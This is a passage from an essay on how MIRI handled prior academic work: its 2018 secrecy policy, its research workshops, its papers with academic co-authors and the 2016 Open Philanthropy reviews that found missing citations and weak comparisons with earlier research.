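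Soares also wanted to protect his colleagues' concentration. He argued that scientists working in isolation may find it easier to develop a new way of thinking because they don't have to keep translating their ideas into the language others use. He found that thinking about how research would look to outsiders took up a surprising amount of attention. He therefore encouraged MIRI's researchers to treat exposition as secondary even in their public work.

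This reason bears most directly on citation, because finding prior work requires that kind of translation. Putting off the translation may well help in the first weeks of a project, but it becomes riskier over the years as more work depends on the new idea.

The fear of helping AI developers was harder to settle, because Soares could not tell in advance which results would be dangerous. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could share a similar safety result with everyone. Probability theory turned out to be central to the development of machine learning. If MIRI found something comparable, publishing it might speed up development of the AI systems it was worried about.

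Researchers who knew this tended to avoid ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. These were impressions of people at MIRI, and Soares did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings.

He also no longer regarded outreach as MIRI's job. He thought outreach already made up a large majority of the work motivated by concern about AGI, and that MIRI was better suited to direct research. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work, so he doubted that they were losing much.

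In a footnote he also complained that academic publishing in AI seemed to have no venue where researchers could report that they used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. He said one difficulty is that the clearer idea usually sounds obvious once somebody has stated it. He apologized for having explained badly, in his own papers for academic readers, what he had been confused about.

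He may have been right about AI conferences, where reviewers like to see a method that outperforms another. But philosophers often publish papers that only clarify a concept, and Muehlhauser had recommended philosophy and cognitive science journals in 2011. A good comparison with earlier work would also have helped with the problem Soares described, because an author can show that an idea was not obvious by pointing to capable people who tried to state it and got it wrong.

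Soares then listed the costs he expected:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers;
- researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights as they came up;
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers;
- donors would have less work to judge it by;
- secrecy would bring social and administrative burdens of its own.

He hoped to offset part of the first drawback and wasn't very worried about the second. MIRI would probably bear the rest in full. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI held back a result, the more likely someone else was to waste effort finding it independently.

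For example, while working on the new research, he had come across a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how an agent can trust its successors. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually". Until it appeared, other people working on that problem would know that a solution existed but would still have to find it themselves.

Under the policy, MIRI's staff could still read journals and search for older results, but they lost one of the main ways of learning about a paper they had missed, which is for a stranger to read their work and point it out. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the unpublished research repeated earlier work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Without the details, other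 researchers can't easily learn which approaches to avoid.

### Policy before research, 2024

In early 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since the previous autumn, said that MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The public and policymakers had also responded better to MIRI's warnings since the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. MIRI would therefore seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and would explain its views to a broad audience. It would continue some research, but probably as a lower priority.

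This decision affected academic publishing differently from the one in 2018. MIRI again wanted outsiders to hear its arguments, but chiefly governments and the general public, who seldom ask how new results relate to earlier ones. One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. They thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and hoped to influence AI companies and build more of a consensus among academics about the risks.

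A reader on the EA Forum asked how publishing MIRI's main views on LessWrong, rather than in peer-reviewed journals or the media, fit with the need to convince many more people. Another person replied that nobody can get into a journal on demand. They added that a friendly journalist can get a piece out within weeks, while academic publication takes ten to a hundred times as long. A third pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades.

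That last reply is a good one when applied to MIRI's long-standing arguments. In 2011 Muehlhauser estimated the delay at two years at most, so an argument from that time could have gone through review several times by 2024. Speed is a better reason for posting a response to the events of 2024 online. After MIRI's agent foundations team left that summer, people outside MIRI largely took over comparing new results in the field with older ones.

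## MIRI's research workshops and its papers with academic co-authors

MIRI's research workshops gave specialists a chance to point out existing theorems while the research was still in progress, before anyone had spent months developing a replacement. Referees see a result only when it is finished, and forum commenters only when it is public. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 workshops between November 2012 and July 2018, 23 of them before the end of 2016.

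| Year | Workshops | Length of each | People at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | about a week | 4 |
| 2013 | 5 | one week, except one of three weeks | 8 to 13 |
| 2014 | 1 | nine days | 9 |
| 2015 | 6 | three days | 9 to 11 |
| 2016 | 10 | one to three days | 8 to 20 |

### Who came to the workshops

The first workshop was an experiment with four people: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. They produced a theorem about truth and probability, and MIRI decided to hold more workshops. For the second, in April 2013, MIRI invited eight more people from Oxford, Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere (MIRI 2013). Only five participants stayed for the full three weeks.

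In MIRI's review of that year, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops and MIRI's written descriptions of open problems were meant to find people to hire, show the problems to more researchers and make progress on them. Finding out what academics had already proved was not one of these aims, though a well-read guest might point out such results.

People could apply online to MIRI's workshops from June 2013. By the end of the year MIRI had received 227 serious applications and judged 60 applicants promising, of whom 23 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of those 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. MIRI also paid the expenses of local groups under a program called MIRIx, partly to find people to invite to the main workshops. It said a MIRIx workshop could be as simple as some friends reading MIRI papers together over snacks. Such groups are better for finding people who like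 MIRI's problems than for finding people who know the problems other researchers work on.

Thirty-five researchers took part in the 2013 workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, and three were faculty at assistant professor level or above. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser listed this among the year's lessons. He thought more experienced researchers would probably know more related results and formal tools, and be better at writing up work for peer review.

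MIRI's director was therefore making part of the critics' case himself in early 2014. Bright mathematicians can learn a new problem in days, but they can't catch up on years of reading that quickly. Nate Soares, for example, prepared for his first workshop by working through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. Textbooks teach a field's established tools, but they seldom cover obscure earlier articles on nearly the same question.

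Some of the guests did know such articles. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who works on probability and decision theory, came in September 2013. Bas Steunebrink, who had written about self-modifying AI with Jürgen Schmidhuber the year before, came to the Oxford workshop in November. The logician Hannes Leitgeb visited for the first day of a workshop that year, when MIRI's staff explained the problems.

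MIRI later had to choose between inviting newcomers and inviting people who already understood its work. MIRI (2014) announced that all nine participants in its May 2014 workshop were "veterans of past workshops". In 2015 it invited newcomers to six short introductory workshops on decision theory, logical uncertainty and agents that reason about their successors. The same four MIRI researchers attended all six, and forty guests each attended one.

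Veterans could start work on the first morning, but they had mostly been reading and discussing the same papers. The newcomers of 2015 had read more widely, but they had only three days and spent part of that time learning what MIRI was asking. Someone who has just understood a problem may not recognize it in an old paper until the following week.

### From a week's discussion to a report

Each workshop in 2013 began with a day or two of tutorials on the problems. Participants sometimes also worked from an existing draft. Yudkowsky brought an unfinished paper on self-modifying agents to the April workshop and later rewrote much of it based on what the group had found.

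In July the group spent about a day going through a paper in which Abram Demski, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proposed a way of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a logical language. One difficulty was universal statements, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A scientist who had checked millions of cases without finding an exception would become more confident in the statement. The participants wanted the probabilities to behave the same way, rising toward 1 whenever such a statement was true.

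They proved that a reasoner that learns all the true universal statements can end up assigning probability 0 to some true statements with one more layer, of the form "for every number there is another number such that...". The reasoner would become certain that these true statements were false. Demski wrote about this in a blog post, and on its list of workshops MIRI still describes the full result as "still being written up".

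Such delays were common. MIRI took about four months to post a draft of the November 2012 theorem. For the December 2013 workshop, it tried setting aside time to write during the week and in the days right after. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein described the outcome as seven short reports in quick and "somewhat dirty form". Jeremy Hahn, a guest from Harvard, wrote one of them. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), several of the reports built on results from the July and November workshops and on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between.

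Short technical reports let outsiders see the results sooner, but an author with two days to write will spend that time getting the proof right. The comparison with earlier work is the easiest part to put off, and nobody has a reason to go back and add it to a short report.

In 2015 most of the guests' projects became posts. The last of the August workshops, for example, led to a post titled "Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited". Readers learned what a visiting philosopher had told the group only if the person writing the post remembered to include it.

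### The conferences of 2015 and 2016

MIRI chose the questions at its own workshops. In 2015 its researchers also took part in a conference at Cambridge on self-prediction in decision theory. Self-prediction is the problem of what you should believe about your own choice while you are still making it. If you are 90% sure you will take the train, it is odd to ask what would be best to do, and your confidence may also be evidence about how other people expect you to act.

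Philosophers had argued about this since at least the 1970s. Wolfgang Spohn, whom Muehlhauser listed as a forerunner of MIRI's decision theory, held that people who are deliberating should not assign probabilities to their own options. MIRI had come to the question by considering a program that can read its own source code. The shared topic gave each group a reason to learn the other's terms, which a post about updateless decision theory would not have given a philosopher.

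The 2016 meeting was larger and less philosophical. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted a 22-day colloquium series at MIRI's office. FHI reported 17 talks, four workshops and over 50 attendees from 25 institutions, with about 15 present on an average day. MIRI's *Research Workshops* gives the attendance at the four workshops as 20, 14, 20 and 20. The workshops covered making AI systems transparent, making them tolerate errors, specifying what people want from them, and how agents should act when they are part of the world they reason about.

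Three of these four subjects were close to what machine learning researchers already worked on, and the guests came from institutions including Google, IBM, Carnegie Mellon and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. FHI credited the series with some new collaborations and a number of new conversations, but didn't name any. MIRI followed it with three small workshops on machine learning that year. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose complaint about LessWrong came up at the start, attended the one in August. He was evidently on good terms with MIRI even though he found that the forums ignored his field.

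### Truth and probability, 2013

The theorem from the first workshop concerns Alfred Tarski's result from the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't contain its own definition of truth. If it had a predicate "true" that worked for every sentence, one could construct a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true.

Christiano came to the workshop with the idea of using probabilities in place of truth. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability P to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. We would like the reasoner to know its own probabilities. The liar's trick seems to forbid this too. Take a sentence W that says

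P(W) < 0.4.

If the reasoner gives W a probability of 0.2 and knows that it does, it knows that W is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives W a probability of 0.7 and knows that it does, it knows that W is false and should give it a probability of 0. A probability of exactly 0.4 also makes W false, because 0.4 is not less than 0.4.

The way out is to let the reasoner know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. For all rational numbers a and b, and every sentence φ, the theorem requires only that

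if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Now the reasoner can give W a probability of exactly 0.4 without contradiction. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.399 and 0.401, and between any closer pair of bounds around 0.4. But it is never certain which side of 0.4 the probability is on, and it gives a 40% chance to "just below". The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool in game theory, and doesn't show how to compute P.

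The four participants spent most of the week proving that one version after another of Christiano's idea failed. The version that worked came a day after the workshop was supposed to end. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the staff called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and claimed only that it gave "what seems to be" the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system reasoning about itself. They had also announced an application to set theory, which they did compare with earlier work, pointing out that similar "fuzzy" set theories had turned out to be incompatible with mathematical induction.

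Three of the paper's four authors had affiliations outside MIRI. But Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on related problems on and off for years, and none of the four specialized in theories of truth. Leitgeb, who did, had published "On the Probabilistic Convention T" in 2008, which also uses probability to relax Tarski's requirement. He kept a truth predicate in the language and required only that a rational person be as confident in "φ is true" as in φ. Christiano and his colleagues dropped the truth predicate and required the reasoner to know its own probabilities. The theorems are different, but anyone interested in the later one would want to know about Leitgeb's.

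Readers then gave the draft the close scrutiny that they never gave the post on conservation of expected evidence. One noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial because the authors had left out a mark that distinguishes the extended language, with P in it, from the original one. Another named a textbook containing the version of Kakutani's theorem that the proof needed. A third explained that Kakutani's own result covers only finite-dimensional spaces, so the authors should cite Ky Fan or Irving Glicksberg. Fallenstein related the paper's unusual definitions to standard ones in probability theory. Demski compared its central principle with two established families of truth theories, those that count too many sentences as true and those that count too few.

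Logicians also took up the result in their own work. Catrin Campbell-Moore, a doctoral student in Munich, attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 and published an article on self-referential probability in the *Review of Symbolic Logic* in 2015. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), which covers probabilities that apply to statements about probability, cites the MIRI draft alongside the academic literature on truth. Leitgeb co-wrote the paper, so his visit may have contributed to the citation. The reference to the draft, which had no journal version, misspells the names of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and drops "of truth" from the title.

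### A theorem prover that trusts itself, 2015

Ramana Kumar of Cambridge came to the same Oxford workshop as Campbell-Moore. He was a major contributor to HOL, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). He and Benya Fallenstein published "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" at the 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving.

MIRI's interest came from an imagined machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will act on its own proofs, which the old version can't predict in detail. So the old version needs the general principle that if its proof system proves φ, then φ is true. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that no consistent system of this kind can prove that principle about itself for every φ.

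Fallenstein and Kumar got part of the way by assuming that an infinite set exists that is larger than the usual axioms guarantee. This let them build a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a mathematical structure in which everything HOL can prove is true. They then wrote software that shows, for a given φ, that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it. When HOL can prove φ, the software therefore produces a checked proof that φ holds. With an endless series of such assumptions, the method extends to "model polymorphism", Fallenstein's technique for letting a system approve successors that are as capable as itself.

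Kumar's contribution is easy to see here because Fallenstein and Soares had already presented the technique, model polymorphism, without him at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI submitted the later paper for review mainly because of Kumar's side of the work. The review was an exception to Open Philanthropy's generally lukewarm verdict on MIRI's papers.

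Kumar also knew the field of theorem proving, where people had studied this question for other reasons. Programmers of theorem provers want these programs to use facts about their own reasoning as shortcuts, and John Harrison had surveyed the subject in 1995. An audience at an interactive theorem proving conference would know that work and could judge whether the new method added to it.

In return, Soares recalled, the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, so he expected reviewers to struggle to see what it had to do with AI. Kumar led a follow-on project with money from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In September 2016 Soares said the project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development first.

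### Learning to predict another learner, 2016

Jan Leike also attended the Oxford workshop, while he was a student at Freiburg, and another in Berkeley in June 2015, after he had moved to the Australian National University. He worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment it doesn't know. He wrote "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI, and it appeared in 2016 at a major conference on uncertainty in AI.

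Economists had named this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two players who play the same game repeatedly, each trying to learn the other's strategy. They showed that if each player starts by giving some positive probability to the other's actual strategy (the "grain of truth"), they will learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

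A grain of truth is surprisingly hard to guarantee. If each player considers every strategy that a computer program could follow, the best response to all of them at once turns out to be one that no program can compute. Each player therefore adopts a strategy that the other had ruled out. Enlarging the list of strategies tends to leave the best response outside it again, and other theorists had proved that no solution exists for some natural lists.

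MIRI contributed the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had published in 2015. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even when that program consults the same device. It avoids the liar paradox in much the same way as the truth theorem, by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Once programs can use the oracle, the list of strategies includes the best response to the whole list.

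That solves the original problem, but the players also have to learn to act well in an unknown world. Leike's field had studied this closely. An agent that always follows its best current guess may never try the action that would show the guess to be wrong. Under Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it now seems, and acts on it for a while before picking again. The three authors proved that players using Thompson sampling approach a Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the game at the start.

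Soares thought this paper was more likely to impress academic reviewers than the one on HOL. He also called reflective oracles a strange tool to use in game theory, and counted that in MIRI's favor. A researcher who knew only the economics would probably not have thought of them, but readers needed the economics to see that the tool had solved a problem people had been stuck on.

### Death in Damascus

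Soares and Ben Levinstein, a philosopher then at Oxford, attended MIRI's three-day workshop on decision theory in August 2015. Their paper "Cheating Death in Damascus" came out in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

The title comes from a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into philosophy in 1978. Death keeps an appointment book, written in advance from very reliable predictions, that lists the city where each person will be when he comes for them. You are in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Whichever city you expect to choose, Death will probably be there, so you would do better to choose the other.

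This case is a problem for causal decision theory, the standard view that you should choose the act with the best effects. Whichever act you are about to choose, the theory recommends the other. Levinstein and Soares used this case and its variants to argue for MIRI's own theory, functional decision theory, which says to choose as if you were determining the output of the procedure that both you and the predictor follow.

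MIRI's earlier writers had mostly motivated their decision theory with programs that read each other's code. Philosophers already cared about Death in Damascus without that set-up, and had published several repairs to causal decision theory because of it. A journal's referees would expect a paper that starts from this example to explain why none of those repairs was enough. Levinstein was trained in that debate, which probably helped the paper more than any particular reference he could add.

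### Whether the co-authors made the difference

The papers co-written with Kumar, Leike and Levinstein might have been well connected to earlier work because of their subjects rather than their co-authors. Experts tend to join projects in their own field. A theorem-prover expert joins a project about theorem provers, where there is a literature to cite, while a problem that no field has taken up has no experts to recruit.

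A comparison of two reference lists lends this some support. Soares's 2016 reply to MIRI's reviewers, much of it about logical uncertainty, lists 17 works, 15 of them by MIRI's researchers and collaborators. The other two are machine learning papers that he mentions only as examples of the practical work MIRI was not attempting. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which MIRI's researchers wrote on logical uncertainty for an academic conference, cites MIRI's own work and at least 13 academic works, including Rudolf Carnap's book on probability and logic, Ian Hacking's 1967 article on people who haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, and Campbell-Moore's 2015 article.

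Neither document had an outside academic among its authors, so co-authorship can't explain the gap. Soares was answering questions about MIRI's papers, so he cited those, while the conference paper had to explain to strangers what was new. This single pair illustrates how much the intended reader matters, but it doesn't prove anything about MIRI's papers as a whole. It also shows that MIRI's researchers could find and cite a good deal of the academic literature by themselves, at least by 2017. The workshops may still have helped, since Campbell-Moore had been to one, though Hacking had not.

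Comparing work on the same idea before and after an outsider joined also keeps the subject roughly fixed. Leike brought the theory of learning in unknown environments to reflective oracles, and with it a stronger theorem. He did not introduce MIRI to game theory, which was already in the title of the 2015 paper on reflective oracles. Kumar changed more, because model polymorphism went from a proposal at a conference on general AI to working software presented to the people best able to find fault with it.

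In both cases MIRI had the central idea before the co-authors joined, as it did with the decision theory in the Damascus paper. The co-authors could explain how the idea related to their own fields and where it would be most useful. But if somebody had already invented it, the co-authors joined too late to save MIRI the work of reinventing it.

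## The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers commissioned by Open Philanthropy

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI and paid computer scientists to read some of its research. Unlike Kumar, Leike and Levinstein, who read MIRI's work as partners, these reviewers had no part in the research. Open Philanthropy asked them, among other things, whether the authors had built on the most relevant prior work.

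### How the reviews worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. It wanted a selection that favored newer staff, because it hoped to learn what one more hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, by then one of its technical advisers, might have helped to write. It settled on these five:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), the theorem-proving paper by Fallenstein and Kumar;
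- "Optimal Predictors" (2015), an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy;
- "Inductive Coherence" (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares;
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor;
- logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, which MIRI had not yet written up.

All but the HOL paper deal with logical uncertainty.

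Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two of these outsiders reviewed each work except the HOL paper, which got one review because so few people had the right background. That makes seven outside reviews, one fewer than the number of outside reviewers, and Open Philanthropy didn't explain the difference.

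Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, heard the result in person and wrote their own assessments. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. At the end, staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

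Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five from outsiders and four from advisers. They cover the HOL paper, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence". Reviews of two other works remain private.

### The verdict and the grant

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Opinions on "Optimal Predictors" were very mixed, and the HOL paper did much better than the rest. Its outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. One outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof.

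Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they expected a supervised student to get substantially more done. Part of a supervisor's job is to tell students what to read, though Open Philanthropy didn't say whether the advisers had this in mind.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda was less promising than other safety research it might fund. It therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. Its reasons for giving anything included the chance that its own assessment was wrong, MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem (from at least 2001), and the time MIRI's senior staff had put into the review.

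Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia, which it explained in terms of practical experience. Apart from Taylor, a recent hire, MIRI's staff had done very little hands-on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced systems. This concern differs from the critics' complaint about citations, because citing every relevant logician would not have given MIRI's staff that experience.

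### What the reviewers said about prior work

Open Philanthropy asked only the outside reviewers its question about prior work. It gave the advisers a different form, mostly about whether the research would make AI safer. The published documents therefore contain at most five direct answers, and one reviewer left the question blank. Several reviewers named missing literature elsewhere in their reports.

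The HOL reviewer was satisfied that the paper built on the most relevant work, "especially since one of the authors was involved in some of that work". That author is presumably Kumar, and his involvement is fairly direct evidence that an academic co-author can help. The reviewer pointed out that Bruno Barras had already used the same kind of assumption about very large sets with a different theorem prover. The new parts were the link to software that updates itself and a working tool that can reason about proof checkers that check proofs about other proof checkers, to any chosen depth. An adviser's one complaint was that the paper did not survey other ways to solve its example problem, so it was hard to tell whether its solution was the only one.

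"Inductive Coherence" has more serious gaps. It describes an algorithm M that takes a sentence φ and a stage n and returns a probability M(n, φ). As n grows, these probabilities approach limits that obey the ordinary rules of probability. The values M(n, φₙ) must also converge whenever each sentence in a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... provably implies the next.

One outside reviewer knew of nobody doing quite the same thing, but would have asked for a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work from the 1960s if refereeing for a journal. Gold studied a learner that hears sentences from an unknown language and guesses its grammar after each one. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct guess and keeps it, even if it never knows it has succeeded.

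The reviewer added that computer scientists had largely moved on from Gold's approach to Leslie Valiant's, in which the learner has to be approximately right, with high probability, after a limited number of examples. The reviewer later objected that someone using MIRI's algorithm who must act at stage n cannot tell how far M(n, φ) is from its limit. Gold's learner has much the same problem, so a comparison with Gold would probably have revealed this objection, and the paper could then have answered it.

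The other outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" did not claim expertise in all of the relevant literature, but named one uncited area, proof complexity, which studies how long proofs have to be. This reviewer noticed that another paper on MIRI's website mentioned some of the same proof systems without citing anyone, so somebody at MIRI had heard of them.

The same reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. Soares agreed that the paper needed them and supplied one in his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The standard axioms for whole numbers include infinitely many axioms of induction, and earlier methods, including one by Demski, treat these as independent of each other. If each had a probability of 0.9, then the probability that the first hundred all hold would be

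0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

and the probability that all of them hold would be 0. A reasoner who starts there can never go on to suppose that ordinary arithmetic is true, because the rules of probability don't allow one to condition on an event of probability 0. Inductive coherence avoids this. Soares knew how his result differed from the older ones, and could have spared the reviewer the question by putting this paragraph in the paper.

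The longest discussion of prior work concerns "Asymptotic Convergence". In online learning, an algorithm makes one prediction after another with the help of "experts", which are just rival prediction rules. Its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = the algorithm's total loss − the best expert's total loss,

and a good algorithm makes the average regret, R(T)/T, shrink toward zero. MIRI's authors wanted to predict the results of ever longer computations, so in their version the algorithm has to wait longer and longer to learn whether it was right. If the result of round n arrives eⁿ rounds late, then after a million rounds the algorithm has seen only 13 results. No algorithm can keep up with the best expert on so little information. The authors therefore assumed that one expert always makes the best prediction possible, and proved that their algorithm's predictions approach that expert's.

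One outside reviewer knew this field well and listed nine works on delayed feedback, some of which MIRI's paper had cited. The reviewer thought that MIRI's researchers knew the literature but had described part of it incorrectly. A 2013 theorem by Joulani, György and Szepesvári allows delays to grow without limit, provided that they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, the delay at round t could be √t rounds, which is 1,000 rounds at round one million. MIRI's researchers had also missed a similar theorem by Quanrud and Khashabi from 2015.

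Neither theorem covers delays as long as eⁿ, so MIRI's problem was still open. But someone who relied on the paper would have thought researchers knew less about growing delays than they actually did.

The reviewer also thought that the field's existing framework would have served perfectly well, and that the paper should have used it instead of reintroducing it in unclear notation. Soares answered that the paper's setup differed from the standard one in ways MIRI cared about. He conceded that the notation was stranger than necessary and explained that "we aren't natives to this subfield".

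Soares had the better argument on another point. The reviewer asked why the simplest standard method hadn't been tried. That method gives more weight to experts with smaller past losses and predicts the weighted average. Soares replied that MIRI had constructed an example to defeat it. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides every outcome in a long run, and a new toss decides every outcome in the next, longer run. By the end of a run of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has a very good record, so the method favors that expert in the next run, which is just as likely to be tails. The paper explicitly discussed a patched version of the method, in which old losses count for less, and showed that it fails too. But MIRI hadn't explained the comparison to the readers most likely to ask for it, since a specialist had read the paper and still didn't know what was wrong with the standard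 method.

The other outside reviewer of this paper believed that nobody else had considered unbounded delays, and that the setup was so new that there was no prior work to build on. If Open Philanthropy had hired only this reviewer, MIRI would not have learned of any papers it had missed. Whether a review catches an old result depends heavily on which specialist the editor picks.

None of the five outside reviewers said that a paper's main result had already been published. Even the reviewer who listed nine works thought both results in "Asymptotic Convergence" were new, though not deep. For these papers, the reviews give little support to the charge of reinvention, except for the framework that MIRI's authors rebuilt. They support the milder complaint that the authors had compared their work too little with related research.

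It would be rash to generalize from this to everything MIRI wrote. Garrabrant and Soares co-wrote both papers with gaps, and Open Philanthropy's sample favored work by new staff. The reviewers could also easily have missed older results, since no one searched the literature systematically.

### Complaints about motivation

Most of the criticism was not about citations. The reviewer who brought up Gold asked why anyone should care about the properties that define inductive coherence, and saw no reason to expect them in a real decision-maker. This reviewer had a similar reaction after glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, which makes it useless in practice. The reviewer who brought up the nine works found it odd to use infinitely many experts and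 unlimited computing power on a problem that arises only because computing power is scarce.

Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. No computer, however fast, can run the best earlier theories of ideal learning, so an algorithm that finishes at all, even after an absurdly long time, is progress. The advisers worried instead that real AI systems would reason by rules of thumb and that problems about formal proof might never come up. These disagreements are about which questions deserve attention, so citing all the relevant prior work would not have settled them.

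### MIRI's forecasts and its objections to the sample

Before the outside reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares gave numerical predictions but warned that he hadn't thought very hard about them.

| Work | Soares's chance of a "good" from outside reviewers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
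| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Both reviewers thought it had little significance |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| HOL paper | 10% | The reviewer praised it |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | 40% or more | Open Philanthropy did not include it |

He based his forecast for "Inductive Coherence" partly on reviews from IJCAI, a large AI conference. He expected a few people to dislike the paper because of some "pet peeve", such as its failure to cite the right related work. Both outside reviewers did name literature missing from the paper, but neither treated this as its main fault.

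Soares was less successful with the HOL paper. He also expected no serious technical flaws, but the specialist in delayed feedback found several gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence". Soares admitted that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. It suggested that its exposition might be weak, or that nobody could easily judge the importance of the results from the papers alone. Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling by itself. The algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relations between statements, while the one in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. The two results interested MIRI because the obvious ways of achieving each seemed incompatible, and its attempts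 to combine them led to logical induction.

MIRI's staff also complained that Open Philanthropy had passed over the one submitted paper written for academic readers, the grain of truth paper with Leike. This is a fair objection to using the reviews to measure MIRI's technical ability, but it matters less for judging scholarship. Leike's paper would probably have been rated higher for its use of prior work, but critics mainly want to know what MIRI's researchers cite without outside help, and the two papers with gaps are better evidence of that.

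Yudkowsky had sent a defense of MIRI's method in advance. He argued that progress in AI safety mostly consists of understanding a problem more clearly. Many people stop at joking that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. It takes some thought to see that the AI should have no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and that nobody knows how to build such an AI. Stuart Armstrong's proposal for building one failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress. He expected that the techniques that eventually work would have a core that can be explained in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

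If he is right, "unimpressive" is a poor measure of whether MIRI's research is useful. But his argument gives MIRI more reason to search the literature. A simple idea is more likely than a long and difficult proof to have occurred to someone already, and that person may well have written it down while working on something else.

MIRI also thought some of its disagreements with the reviewers would take longer conversations to resolve. One critic on the EA Forum found this hard to accept after Dewey's 100 hours, especially since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. Soares took part of the blame for explaining the agenda badly to Dewey. The missing references are a much simpler matter, since an author can check what Joulani and his colleagues proved without a long conversation.

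### The 2017 renewal

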